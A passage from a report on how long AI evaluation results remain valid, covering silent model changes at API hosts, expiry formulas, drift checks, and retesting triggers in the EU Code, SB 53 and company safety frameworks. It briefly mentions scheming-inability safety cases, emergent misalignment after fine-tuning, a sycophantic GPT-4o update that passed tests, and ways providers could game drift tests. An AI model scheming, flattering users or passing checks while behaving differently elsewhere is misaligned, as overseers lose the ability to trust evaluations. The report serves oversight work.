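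Including other conditions shortens the period. Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed five open-source harnesses, the least active of which averaged 1.5 releases a week, or 78 a year. If one release in a hundred is material, the harness adds 0.78 material changes a year to the sum, compared with 0.17 from the model's endpoint (0.86 × 0.2). With both included, the chance of a material change reaches 10% after about 40 days instead of seven months.

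### How much the rate varies

An average across providers can be badly wrong for any one of them. The table shows the formula's results for several rates, again with every detected change counted as material.

| Rate used | Changes a year | No change after 1 month | No change after 6 months | Days until a 10% chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 83% | 33% | 17 |
| All ten providers | 0.86 | 93% | 65% | 45 |
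| xAI | 0.4 | 97% | 82% | 96 |
| OpenAI, highest plausible rate | 0.43 | 96% | 81% | 89 |

For the OpenAI row, Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. If the true rate were λ changes per endpoint-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be exp(−6.9λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.43, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 0.43. The validity period could therefore be as short as three months.

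Hyperbolic, another host, also had no detected changes in 2025, but monitoring covered only 1.8 endpoint-years, so the result is consistent with a rate of up to 1.7 changes a year. A second round of monitoring in early 2026 did find a change there.

That second round comes from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by several of the same researchers. They searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are tied, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one of them more likely. The method doesn't need log probabilities. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, which gives a 10% point of 16 days.

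The higher figure doesn't prove that providers now change their models more often. The researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, and eight events are consistent with a rate of about 1.0 to 4.7 changes a year. The 37 changes in the earlier study are consistent with roughly 0.6 to 1.2 a year, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

### Gradual improvement

The second model is for "cannot" claims, which get weaker as people learn to draw more out of the same weights. Suppose the firm claims that nobody can get the assistant's model to complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Then

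T = (threshold − score − error margin) / monthly gain

Suppose a firm claims that a model scores below 60% on a test. If the best score the firm could get was 40%, its error margin is 8 points, and better harnesses and prompts add 3 points a month, the claim lasts (60 − 40 − 8) / 3 = 4 months. These figures are invented.

A result closer to the threshold expires much sooner. With a score of 50% instead of 40%, the same calculation gives two-thirds of a month, or about 20 days. Halving the distance to the threshold cut the validity period by five-sixths because the error margin didn't shrink and took up 8 of the remaining 10 points. At 52%, the validity period is zero, and the test doesn't support the claim even on the day it ends.

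A bigger test also helps most in this case. Four times as many tasks would halve the error margin to 4 points. That would lengthen the period by a third for the model that scored 40%, from 4 months to 5.3, and triple it for the model that scored 50%, from 20 days to two months.

The monthly gain is the least reliable number in the formula. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from a single change of harness, while later releases of mature harnesses have added almost nothing, so an average of 3 points a month would describe neither case. An evaluator can subtract a reserve for one jump of a plausible size. A reserve of 6 points would cut the estimate from four months to two, but a 36-point jump would still invalidate the claim as soon as someone found it.

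The formula can also run backwards. If the firm already knows that it will retest every six months, it can work out the highest score that would keep the claim safe until then: 60 − 8 − (3 × 6) = 34%. A score above 34% would call for an earlier test. Google's safety framework uses a similar idea, in which early warning tests have an alert threshold set below the dangerous level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its provision for testing more often, or moving the alert threshold, if fast progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate. The reviewers gave it 25% on how it accounts for improvements after training, and asked for more detail on how Google makes sure the buffer is wide enough. (Their review predates version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).)

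Other safety arguments give no figure. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged important weaknesses in the argument but maintained that it would hold in the near future. Without a threshold, a margin and a rate of gain, a reader can't tell whether the near future means three months or a year.

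### Checking instead of assuming

Both models are forecasts, and an evaluator who can still reach the system can replace part of the forecast with a check. The simplest check is to rerun a fixed set of tasks after an update and count how many outcomes differ. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a paper on judging whole deployed systems, define a drift statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

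Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t produces for it, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which the kind of outcome changes from one version to the next.

D can reveal changes that don't show up in an average. Suppose the assistant solves 72 of 100 tasks in both January and July, but in July it fails 9 that it used to solve and solves 9 that it used to fail. The score is the same, but D is 18% because 18 results changed. This would matter to a bank whose work resembles the 9 tasks the assistant now fails.

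Some of that 18% will be due to chance. When Liu and Han repeated runs of coding agents with nothing changed, 13% of the hard tasks switched between success and failure. The firm therefore needs to run the January version twice and compare D between those two runs with D between the versions.

Abbas and colleagues point out that a nonzero D isn't necessarily bad, since an update may fix things. They also warn that D misses changes in content. If the old version answered a question correctly and the new one answers it incorrectly, the outcome is "answer" both times, so they recommend scoring correctness as well. When the outcome is simply pass or fail, the score can't have changed by more than D. If D is below 1%, a score that was 72% on those tasks is still between 71% and 73%.

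Even a perfect match leaves some doubt. If the chance of a difference on each request is D, the chance of finding none in n independent requests is (1 − D)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

D_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 1% for 300 requests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping evidence about AI systems up to date, gives 29 clean trials for a limit of 10% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many requests.

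The limit applies only to requests like the ones tested, so 300 clean bug fixes are no evidence about new features. The requests also have to be independent. If the firm wrote 30 tasks and reworded each one ten times, it may have little more information than 30 tasks would give, and the limit could be nearly 10%.

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. Daily tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm should produce about nine in six months. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Stability Monitor, which watches for changes in the text of a model's answers. It compares each new set of answers with a fixed baseline and accumulates the evidence using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. When e-values are combined correctly over time, their combined value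 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if nothing changes, no matter how often the evaluator checks. Once the evidence passes its threshold, Stability Monitor records a change and takes the latest answers as the new baseline.

Frequently rerunning a full benchmark is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day, and shut down after 40 days. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* estimates that checking for tied tokens every hour would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

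### How laboratories set recalibration intervals

Laboratories have a similar problem with their balances and thermometers, which were accurate when last calibrated and may not be now. In their current joint guidance, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) advise basing the first interval between calibrations on an assessment of risk (ILAC and OIML, 2022). The factors include how precise the laboratory needs to be, how heavily it uses the instrument, how much the instrument tends to drift, and published data on similar devices.

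They then expect the laboratory to adjust the interval as results come in, and they don't recommend a fixed interval unless a standard requires one. New equipment needs more frequent calibration until its behaviour is clear. This is good advice for AI evaluators too. A newly released model has no track record, so its first retest should come early.

The guidance describes several ways to adjust the interval, and some carry over better than others.

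The "staircase" method lengthens the interval after a good result and shortens it after a bad one. The previous edition of ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) suggests lengthening it when the error is within about 80% of the permitted maximum. If the firm allowed the assistant's score to move by 5 points, a change of under 4 points after one month would justify waiting two months for the next test. But a score of 72% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so most changes to the interval would be due to chance. The firm would need a much larger test for the method to work.

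Another method measures the interval in hours of use instead of months, which suits thermocouples and other instruments that wear out. The weights of a frozen model don't wear out, but an assistant with memory does change with use, so an interval of, say, 1,000 stored interactions would make more sense for it than three months.

For complex instruments, a laboratory can check a few critical readings every day and do a full calibration only when one of them is out of bounds. The guidance calls this "black-box" testing, and it closely resembles using an inexpensive alarm to decide when to rerun a capability test. The 2007 edition warns that the instrument may be failing on something the daily check doesn't measure, and that the checking device may itself change. In AI testing, the first problem would occur if the alarm sent the model only the letter "x" while the provider changed how the model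 handles long inputs, and the second if a provider updated the AI model used as a grader.

The comparison fails because instruments and deployed models change for different reasons. Metrologists define instrumental drift as a continuous or incremental change in an instrument's readings, due to changes in the instrument itself. A spring that weakened by 1% last year will probably weaken by about 1% this year, so past records help set the next calibration interval. With a pinned model, the provider may leave it unchanged for eight months and then decide to replace it overnight. ILAC and OIML note that control charts, which plot past results to work out the best interval, are unsuitable for equipment that doesn't drift.

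A laboratory also owns its instruments, so it knows when someone has repaired or adjusted one and can recalibrate it before relying on it. The bank may not know that its assistant has changed. A laboratory also checks its balance against a reference weight that hardly changes for years, whereas the tasks and websites in an AI test go out of date too.

So the staircase and the control chart are of limited use for hosted models, but evaluators should still follow the principle behind them, which is to set the first interval cautiously and change it in response to evidence.

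### A score that falls with time

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a single number for how well the available evidence supports a decision. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that decision D is justified by evidence E. (This D is a decision, not the drift statistic.) An organisation should act only if the confidence is above a threshold τ, which it sets in advance and which is higher when more is at stake. As the evidence ages, the confidence falls, and they illustrate this with an exponential curve:

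Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ · exp(−λt)

The decision needs new evidence once the curve drops below the threshold τ, at t = ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ. Srivastava and Sah suggest that a simple classifier in a stable setting could stay above the threshold for years, and an AI agent in a changing market for only weeks.

The paper acknowledges that its score is a conceptual construct with no prescribed way of measuring it, and that its curve is an illustration that wasn't derived from anything. It also acknowledges that real evidence often loses its value in sudden steps. Another flaw is that the curve is an exponential, which falls towards zero, while the paper says confidence should fall towards whatever it would be with no evidence at all. Someone with no test results could still be fairly confident that a small model can't run a company, so the floor should often be well above zero.

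The first model in this section assumes that one material change makes the old evidence worthless. Confidence then falls in proportion to the chance that no such change has happened, and λ, which otherwise has no definite meaning, is the rate of material changes, Σ λᵢpᵢ. Suppose the bank starts with a confidence of 0.95 and requires at least 0.85. At 0.86 material changes a year, its confidence falls to 0.85 after about 47 days. This estimate is usable, but only as reliable as the rate and share used to calculate it.

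Each claim about a system needs its own confidence curve, because findings that the system can do something usually stay valid longer than findings that it cannot. The curve should jump when new information arrives. A recheck that confirms the result raises confidence, and a release note announcing a new model should lower it the same day.

The threshold, τ, is the most useful part of the proposal. An organisation that sets it before seeing any results can't later accept old evidence just because a new test would be inconvenient.

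### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for sudden changes assumes that they occur independently, but some are clustered. Chauvin and colleagues detected three changes to one model on Nebius between August and October 2025, and three to another on Fireworks between June and December. Clustering was mild across all 189 endpoints. The 37 changes affected 29 endpoints, compared with about 34 expected if the changes had occurred at random and every endpoint had been monitored for the same length of time. A provider that has just changed a model may soon change it again, so evaluators should use a shorter interval after a change instead of restarting the same one.

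Several providers can also change a model at around the same time. On 29 January 2026 the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion, and recorded this in its public changelog. Six days earlier it had redirected requests for one version of DeepSeek-V3 to a newer version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports changes to that DeepSeek version at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and suggests that both may have made a similar swap. A bank that keeps a second host as a backup could find that both hosts had changed its model in the same month.

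At some endpoints, it is hard to say what counts as a change. Stability Monitor flagged one host at almost every check, so the formula would give it a validity period of hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that ongoing variation in hardware and software can make it hard to distinguish a change from permanent instability. For such an endpoint, an evaluator would do better to spread the test over many days and report the range of scores.

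A new tool has little or no track record to show how often it changes. If no changes have been observed, the 95% upper limit on the rate of change is about 3 divided by the observation time, so a search tool that hasn't changed in its first month could still be changing 36 times a year. Data from similar tools would help, but someone has to judge which tools are similar. Any expiry date for a result that depends on a new tool is a guess, and it is safer to retest whenever the tool changes.

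One release can also change several conditions at once, and then adding their rates counts the same event more than once. Suppose the vendor ships four releases a year, each of which changes the harness, the tools and the default budget, and each change has a 10% chance of being material. Adding the rates for the three conditions gives 1.2 material changes a year and a 55% chance of none in six months. If the material changes always came in the same releases, there would be only 0.4 material releases a year and an 82% chance of none in six months. The true chance could also be below 55%, because three changes that are harmless separately may be material together. Counting releases is therefore better than counting changes to each condition.

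Since the forecasts are this uncertain, an expiry date should not be the only safeguard. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should state which kinds of change would invalidate a claim, because otherwise monitoring can detect a change without showing whether the old evidence still applies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example that combines an expiry date with a list of such changes. Its safety claim about a coding agent is valid for three months, but only for a stated model version, harness and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it until it passes the evaluation again.

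*R-BED* matches the response to the size of the change. Each piece of evidence has a record of the parts it depends on and how critical each one is. By default, a major change to a critical part invalidates the evidence, a minor change calls for a new test, and a patch calls for human review. The responses are milder for less critical parts. These defaults are illustrative, and they don't capture the cumulative effect of many small patches, so *R-BED* recommends a separate limit on total change.

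The January firm could state in its report that the 72% result holds for six weeks or until the vendor changes the model, the harness or the tools, whichever comes first. It could add that it will rerun the full test after ten minor updates, even if none of them looked important.

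## Rules for when a model must be tested again

The firm that tested the coding assistant can print an expiry date on its report, but it can't make anyone run a new test when that date passes. Laws, codes of practice and companies' own safety policies can require one. Each needs a trigger, a condition set in advance that requires a new evaluation or a disclosure.

### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to retest at fixed intervals, such as every six months. Anyone can check whether a company has met the deadline, but the schedule doesn't depend on whether the system has changed. If a material change is equally likely on any day, it will come on average three months before the next test, and people will rely on an outdated result until then. If nothing has changed, the company pays for a test it didn't need.

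A training compute trigger requires a new test once a developer has used a set amount of additional compute to train a model. Developers track this amount closely, so they can plan for the test. But a new system prompt, harness or tool requires no training, so it doesn't set off the trigger. A new harness alone can raise a score a great deal, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. A small amount of training can also change a model's behavior a lot, as emergent misalignment shows.

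Some rules name particular changes that require a new test, such as a new tool or a larger budget. The company knows about these changes beforehand, so it can test before it releases them. However, nobody can list every change that might matter, and the list usually covers only what the company does itself, so it would miss an attacker building a better harness. A long list also creates a lot of work, since some harnesses have a new release every few days.

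The last kind of trigger is a measured shift in behaviour. Someone runs a fixed set of tests regularly, and a large enough change in the results triggers a full evaluation. The tests can reveal a change whatever its cause, but only in behaviour they measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, passed the company's standard tests, none of which measured flattery.

### The EU Code of Practice

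The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* uses all four kinds. It is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

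Under the Code, versions with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards all count as one model. A risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions.

Under Measure 1.2, a company runs light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout the model's life. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing a model uses while it works) or affordances, which include the tools it can use. It has to justify its choice of points in its safety framework. Light tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations, so a company can run them often. If test results, user reports or serious incidents raise concerns, the company has to widen its assessment or carry out a full one.

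A company must always complete a full assessment before releasing a model. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining its reasoning.

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin in that decision. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. The company also has to define at least one level of risk that the model hasn't reached. The margin also determines how long a "cannot" claim stays valid, but the Code doesn't set its size or how long it should last. A company could call its margin appropriate without stating the rate of improvement it had assumed, and readers couldn't then work out when the margin would run out.

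Measure 7.2 is the most useful for anyone relying on an old result. It requires the Model Report to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that the case assumes no more than 50 million tokens per task and no tool for scanning networks. If the developer later raises the limit to 100 million, there is no need to argue about whether the change matters, because it breaks a stated assumption. The weakness is that developers write the conditions themselves, and a condition can be as vague as "a significant increase in capability", which commits the developer to very little.

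Measure 7.6 covers what happens next. The company has to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety case. The examples include:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come true;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute;
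- people are using the model differently or have built it into different systems;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new developments cast doubt on the old tests or greatly improve testing methods.

The last example matters because it can apply when the company has changed nothing. A much better harness from another company could be a reason to reopen the assessment.

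If the company deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment and the updated report before making the change available. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after finding out about the change. A full assessment doesn't always require repeating every test, because the company can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

A company must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model for every risk.

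A company could claim the exception for unchanged models even when its old finding that a model can't do something is out of date. Suppose the weights, tools and budget are the same as in January, but outsiders have learned to get much more out of the model. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, its capabilities haven't changed, because it would have succeeded in January too under the right conditions. The company would still have to update its report under Measure 7.6 if it knew about the new methods, but a regular deadline is meant to catch what the company hasn't noticed.

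### Testing for expected use, and the exemption for similar models

Appendix 3.2 of the Code reduces the need for retesting by making the original test broader. Evaluators have to draw out as much capability as relevant attackers could, and to test with harnesses and tools equivalent to those in the model's expected use. Expected use includes what the developer plans, and also any use of similar models that the developer knows about and can't rule out for its own. So if rival models already come with web search, a developer will often have to test with web search even if it has no plans to offer it. If it adds web search later, the original test may already cover it.

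This is the same approach as setting a condition at its worst credible value, and it also depends on foreseeing what people will build. Rivals may not yet have offered the tool when the developer ran its tests.

A developer can avoid some of the work if its new model is similar to a "safe reference model", which is one that has completed a full assessment or was on the market before the European Commission published the chapter. The developer must know the reference model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-related capability, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

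If the model qualifies for every relevant risk, the developer can skip the six-month updates and the outside evaluations. This is reasonable for a smaller, weaker version of a model that has been through the full process, but less reassuring when the reference model predates the Code and may never have been assessed to that standard.

Small increases could also add up. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Its definition doesn't seem to stop a developer from using model A as the reference for model B, and later B as the reference for C, provided B has completed its own assessment. If each model scored one point more than the one before, the tenth successor would be ten points above A without having been compared with it. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty about the comparison, but it doesn't also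 require a comparison with a fixed older model, which would show the total increase.

### When someone else modifies the model

A customer or another company may change a model after its developer has tested it. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, also from July 2025, the modifier takes on a provider's duties if the change uses more than an indicative threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

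Very few customers will come near this threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to cause broad misalignment in GPT-4o. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is nearly two million times as high.

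The threshold is better understood as a rule about who is responsible than as a rule about when behaviour has changed. It would make little sense to give every bank that fine-tunes a model the duties of a frontier developer. But the original developer tested its own version, so when a modifier falls below the threshold, there may be nobody who has to test the version in use. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around a model.

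California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

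SB 53 sets no threshold for "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Publishing these criteria is an improvement on deciding case by case in private, though two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. Because SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, whether a company runs new tests depends largely on its own framework.

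### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, has the best-documented history.

Under its early policy, Anthropic would test a model again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute measures performance, so it rises fourfold if a better training method makes a model perform as well as one trained with four times the computing, even if the developer used no more computing.

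Anthropic found the three-month interval hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines had led teams to put speed ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

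A rushed test with weak elicitation can understate what a model can do, so relying on a good test for six months may be better than relying on a bad one for three. But the longer interval gives outsiders twice as long to find a better harness before Anthropic tests the model again.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied its two triggers to existing models as well as new ones, so an old model could need testing again because elicitation had improved, even if its weights had not changed. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute and five months of accumulated improvements would have set off neither trigger, though the executive in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment.

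Version 2.2 also dealt with the period after the test more directly than most policies. Testers had to leave headroom in case someone raised the model to a dangerous level in the following months, either after stealing it or through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. They also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise from further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. An earlier version had required a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level, but Anthropic found that it couldn't make confident predictions about such a buffer with its methods.

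Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 2026, has neither the fourfold trigger nor the six-month one. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its released models and some that only its staff use, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The information in a report could therefore be about seven months old just before the next one appears.

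Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas.

The new system regularly reviews every released model, not only the newest, which is a clear advantage. Each report has to include evaluations of the models it covers, but the policy doesn't require these evaluations to be new. Anthropic could meet the schedule by reprinting January's scores in July with a new discussion. Whether an extra analysis is required also depends on a comparison between models, so it isn't clear that giving an existing model a new tool or a much larger budget would require one.

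Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how quickly such a document can go out of date. METR reviewed its section on automated AI research, assessing models as of 15 July, and published its findings 113 days later, on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time.

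Five days later, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met a related threshold in its policy, which concerns AI research doubling the pace of progress in AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both observed and expected progress. Such a threshold can lead to action before a dangerous model exists, but outsiders can't check a forecast by running a test.

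Anthropic has also had trouble defining that threshold. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not.

### Other companies' frameworks

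OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tied retesting to multiples of effective compute at first, and later to descriptions of the change to the model. The table compares an early version of each policy with a later one.

| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months of improvements (2023) | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model (July 2026) |
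| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | New frontier models, and changes such as significant new features that make the existing report no longer reasonably apply (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (May 2024) | First external release, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (September 2025) |

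Under the early rules, a fivefold increase in effective compute would have triggered a test at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind. Nobody had strong evidence for any of the three thresholds, but an outsider who knew the increase could have said whether a test was due. The later rules cover more kinds of change, and OpenAI's wording could include a new tool that needs no training. But the company that wants to release the product usually decides whether a change is "significant", "meaningful" or "material".

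### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes when it approves the device. The agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI software two years later.

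A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking permission again, as long as it follows the plan. Any change outside the plan must go through the usual process.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours on lung scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two more makes of scanner. The company could release a new version under the plan only if that version found at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raised no more false alarms than the current version.

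Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer still tests every version but doesn't need a new authorisation for changes the plan covers. The plan also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results. Under Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, the company instead lists the conditions under which its safety case would fail. A change the company didn't foresee automatically needs a new review under the FDA approach because it falls outside the plan, whereas under Measure 7.2 it isn't on the list, so somebody has to notice it and decide that it matters.

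The FDA's approach would suit planned changes to the coding assistant. Its vendor could state in January that it might add search tools or raise the budget to 50 million tokens, and name the tests that each change would have to pass. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model. A medical device has an intended use, and the plan has to keep the device within it. A general-purpose model has no such limit, so passing a fixed set of tests is weaker evidence of what people will do with it. The FDA can also refuse a plan, whereas the Code requires companies to report to the AI Office but not to wait for its approval.

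### What counts as material

Most of these rules depend on words such as "material" or "substantial". Abraham and Bucknall object that governance frameworks rarely tie these words to clear thresholds of behaviour. The EU Code's glossary, for example, defines "appropriate" and describes one kind of outside attacker as about ten professionals with up to €1 million, but has no entry for "material".

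One reason to leave "material" undefined is that whether a change is material depends on the claim being made, so no single number would work for every model and every risk. Under Measure 7.6, the test is whether the change undermines the company's own safety case. But this justifies leaving the word undefined only if the safety case is specific enough for someone else to see what would undermine it.

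Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague terms with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score or refusal behaviour moves past a set limit, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a set limit | Update the documentation |
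| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, budget or tokenizer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The best part of the proposal is that different changes have different consequences. The EU Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A team doing one evaluation at a time could finish about 13 a year, far fewer than the 78 yearly releases of the least active harness that Ben Sghaier and colleagues followed. Nobody could fully evaluate every release, but a company could easily add a line to a public log for each one. An outside evaluator who saw in the log that the budget had increased tenfold would know to test again.

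The component trigger also fills the largest gap in most rules. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current duties apply mainly to the model, while many changes happen in the system around it. This is true of the compute thresholds but slightly less true of the EU Code, which names tools and inference compute and requires companies to give the AI Office the system prompt. However, companies send Model Reports to regulators, and the Code requires a public summary only where it is needed to deal with systemic risks, so the bank would learn more from a public log.

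The proposal has its own gap, because none of its three triggers is based on time. If a provider leaves a system unchanged for a year while outsiders build better harnesses, the provider's own tests may give the same results as before, and the triggers might not apply. A regular deadline like the Code's six months, but without the exception for unchanged models, would fix this.

### The case against fixed thresholds

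A fixed threshold needs a large test to work well. Suppose a rule required a full evaluation whenever a score moved by 5 points on a test of 100 tasks. If 13% of outcomes switch by chance, as in Liu and Han's repeated runs, an unchanged system's score would move by 5 points or more in about one comparison in five. A test of 1,000 such tasks would almost never give this false alarm, but it would require running ten times as many tasks. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms without a larger test, but it would miss more real changes.

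Companies can also game these rules. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could tune its system to keep its answers stable on the reference tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, but accept that neither would solve the problem completely. A provider could also split one large update into five small ones that each stay below the limit that triggers a new test. Abraham and Bucknall leave open where the limits should be and which behaviours matter most.

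Rules based on judgement are easier to game than fixed thresholds. A company can avoid a test by deciding that a change isn't material, and outsiders may never learn that the question came up. With a fixed threshold, the company at least has to produce a number that others can check.

Fixed thresholds seem best for deciding when a model must be reviewed, and judgement for deciding how much to test. A company could run an inexpensive fixed test after every major change and publish the result. If the result shifted a lot, the company would have to either evaluate the system in full or explain publicly why it hadn't. A false alarm would then require only an explanation, not a month of work. The EU Code's light tests already serve roughly this purpose, but companies choose the trigger points and don't have to publish the results.

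Outside testing would make gaming harder, and the Code already includes a narrower form of the legal protection for benchmarking that Abraham and Bucknall want. Companies that sign it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. The company chooses the evaluators by its own published criteria, so the promise would protect the firm that tested the coding assistant only if the company had selected that firm.

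### A new tool and a tenfold budget

Suppose all these rules apply to a model that a developer releases in January. The developer's safety case rests partly on the claim that nobody can get the model to complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. In the developer's tests, the model completed 40% of the tasks, plus or minus 8 points, with a limit of 10 million tokens per task. In April the developer connects the model to a network-scanning tool and raises the limit to 100 million tokens, without changing the weights.

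| Rule | Does the April change require action? |
|---|---|
| A test every six months | Not until July |
| A fourfold increase in effective compute from training | No, because there has been no new training |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Yes, if the change materially undermines the safety case: a new assessment before release |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own criteria make this a substantial modification |
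| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Perhaps not until the next Risk Report, within six months |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Yes, if the old report no longer reasonably applies |
| Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger | Yes, disclosure of both changes |

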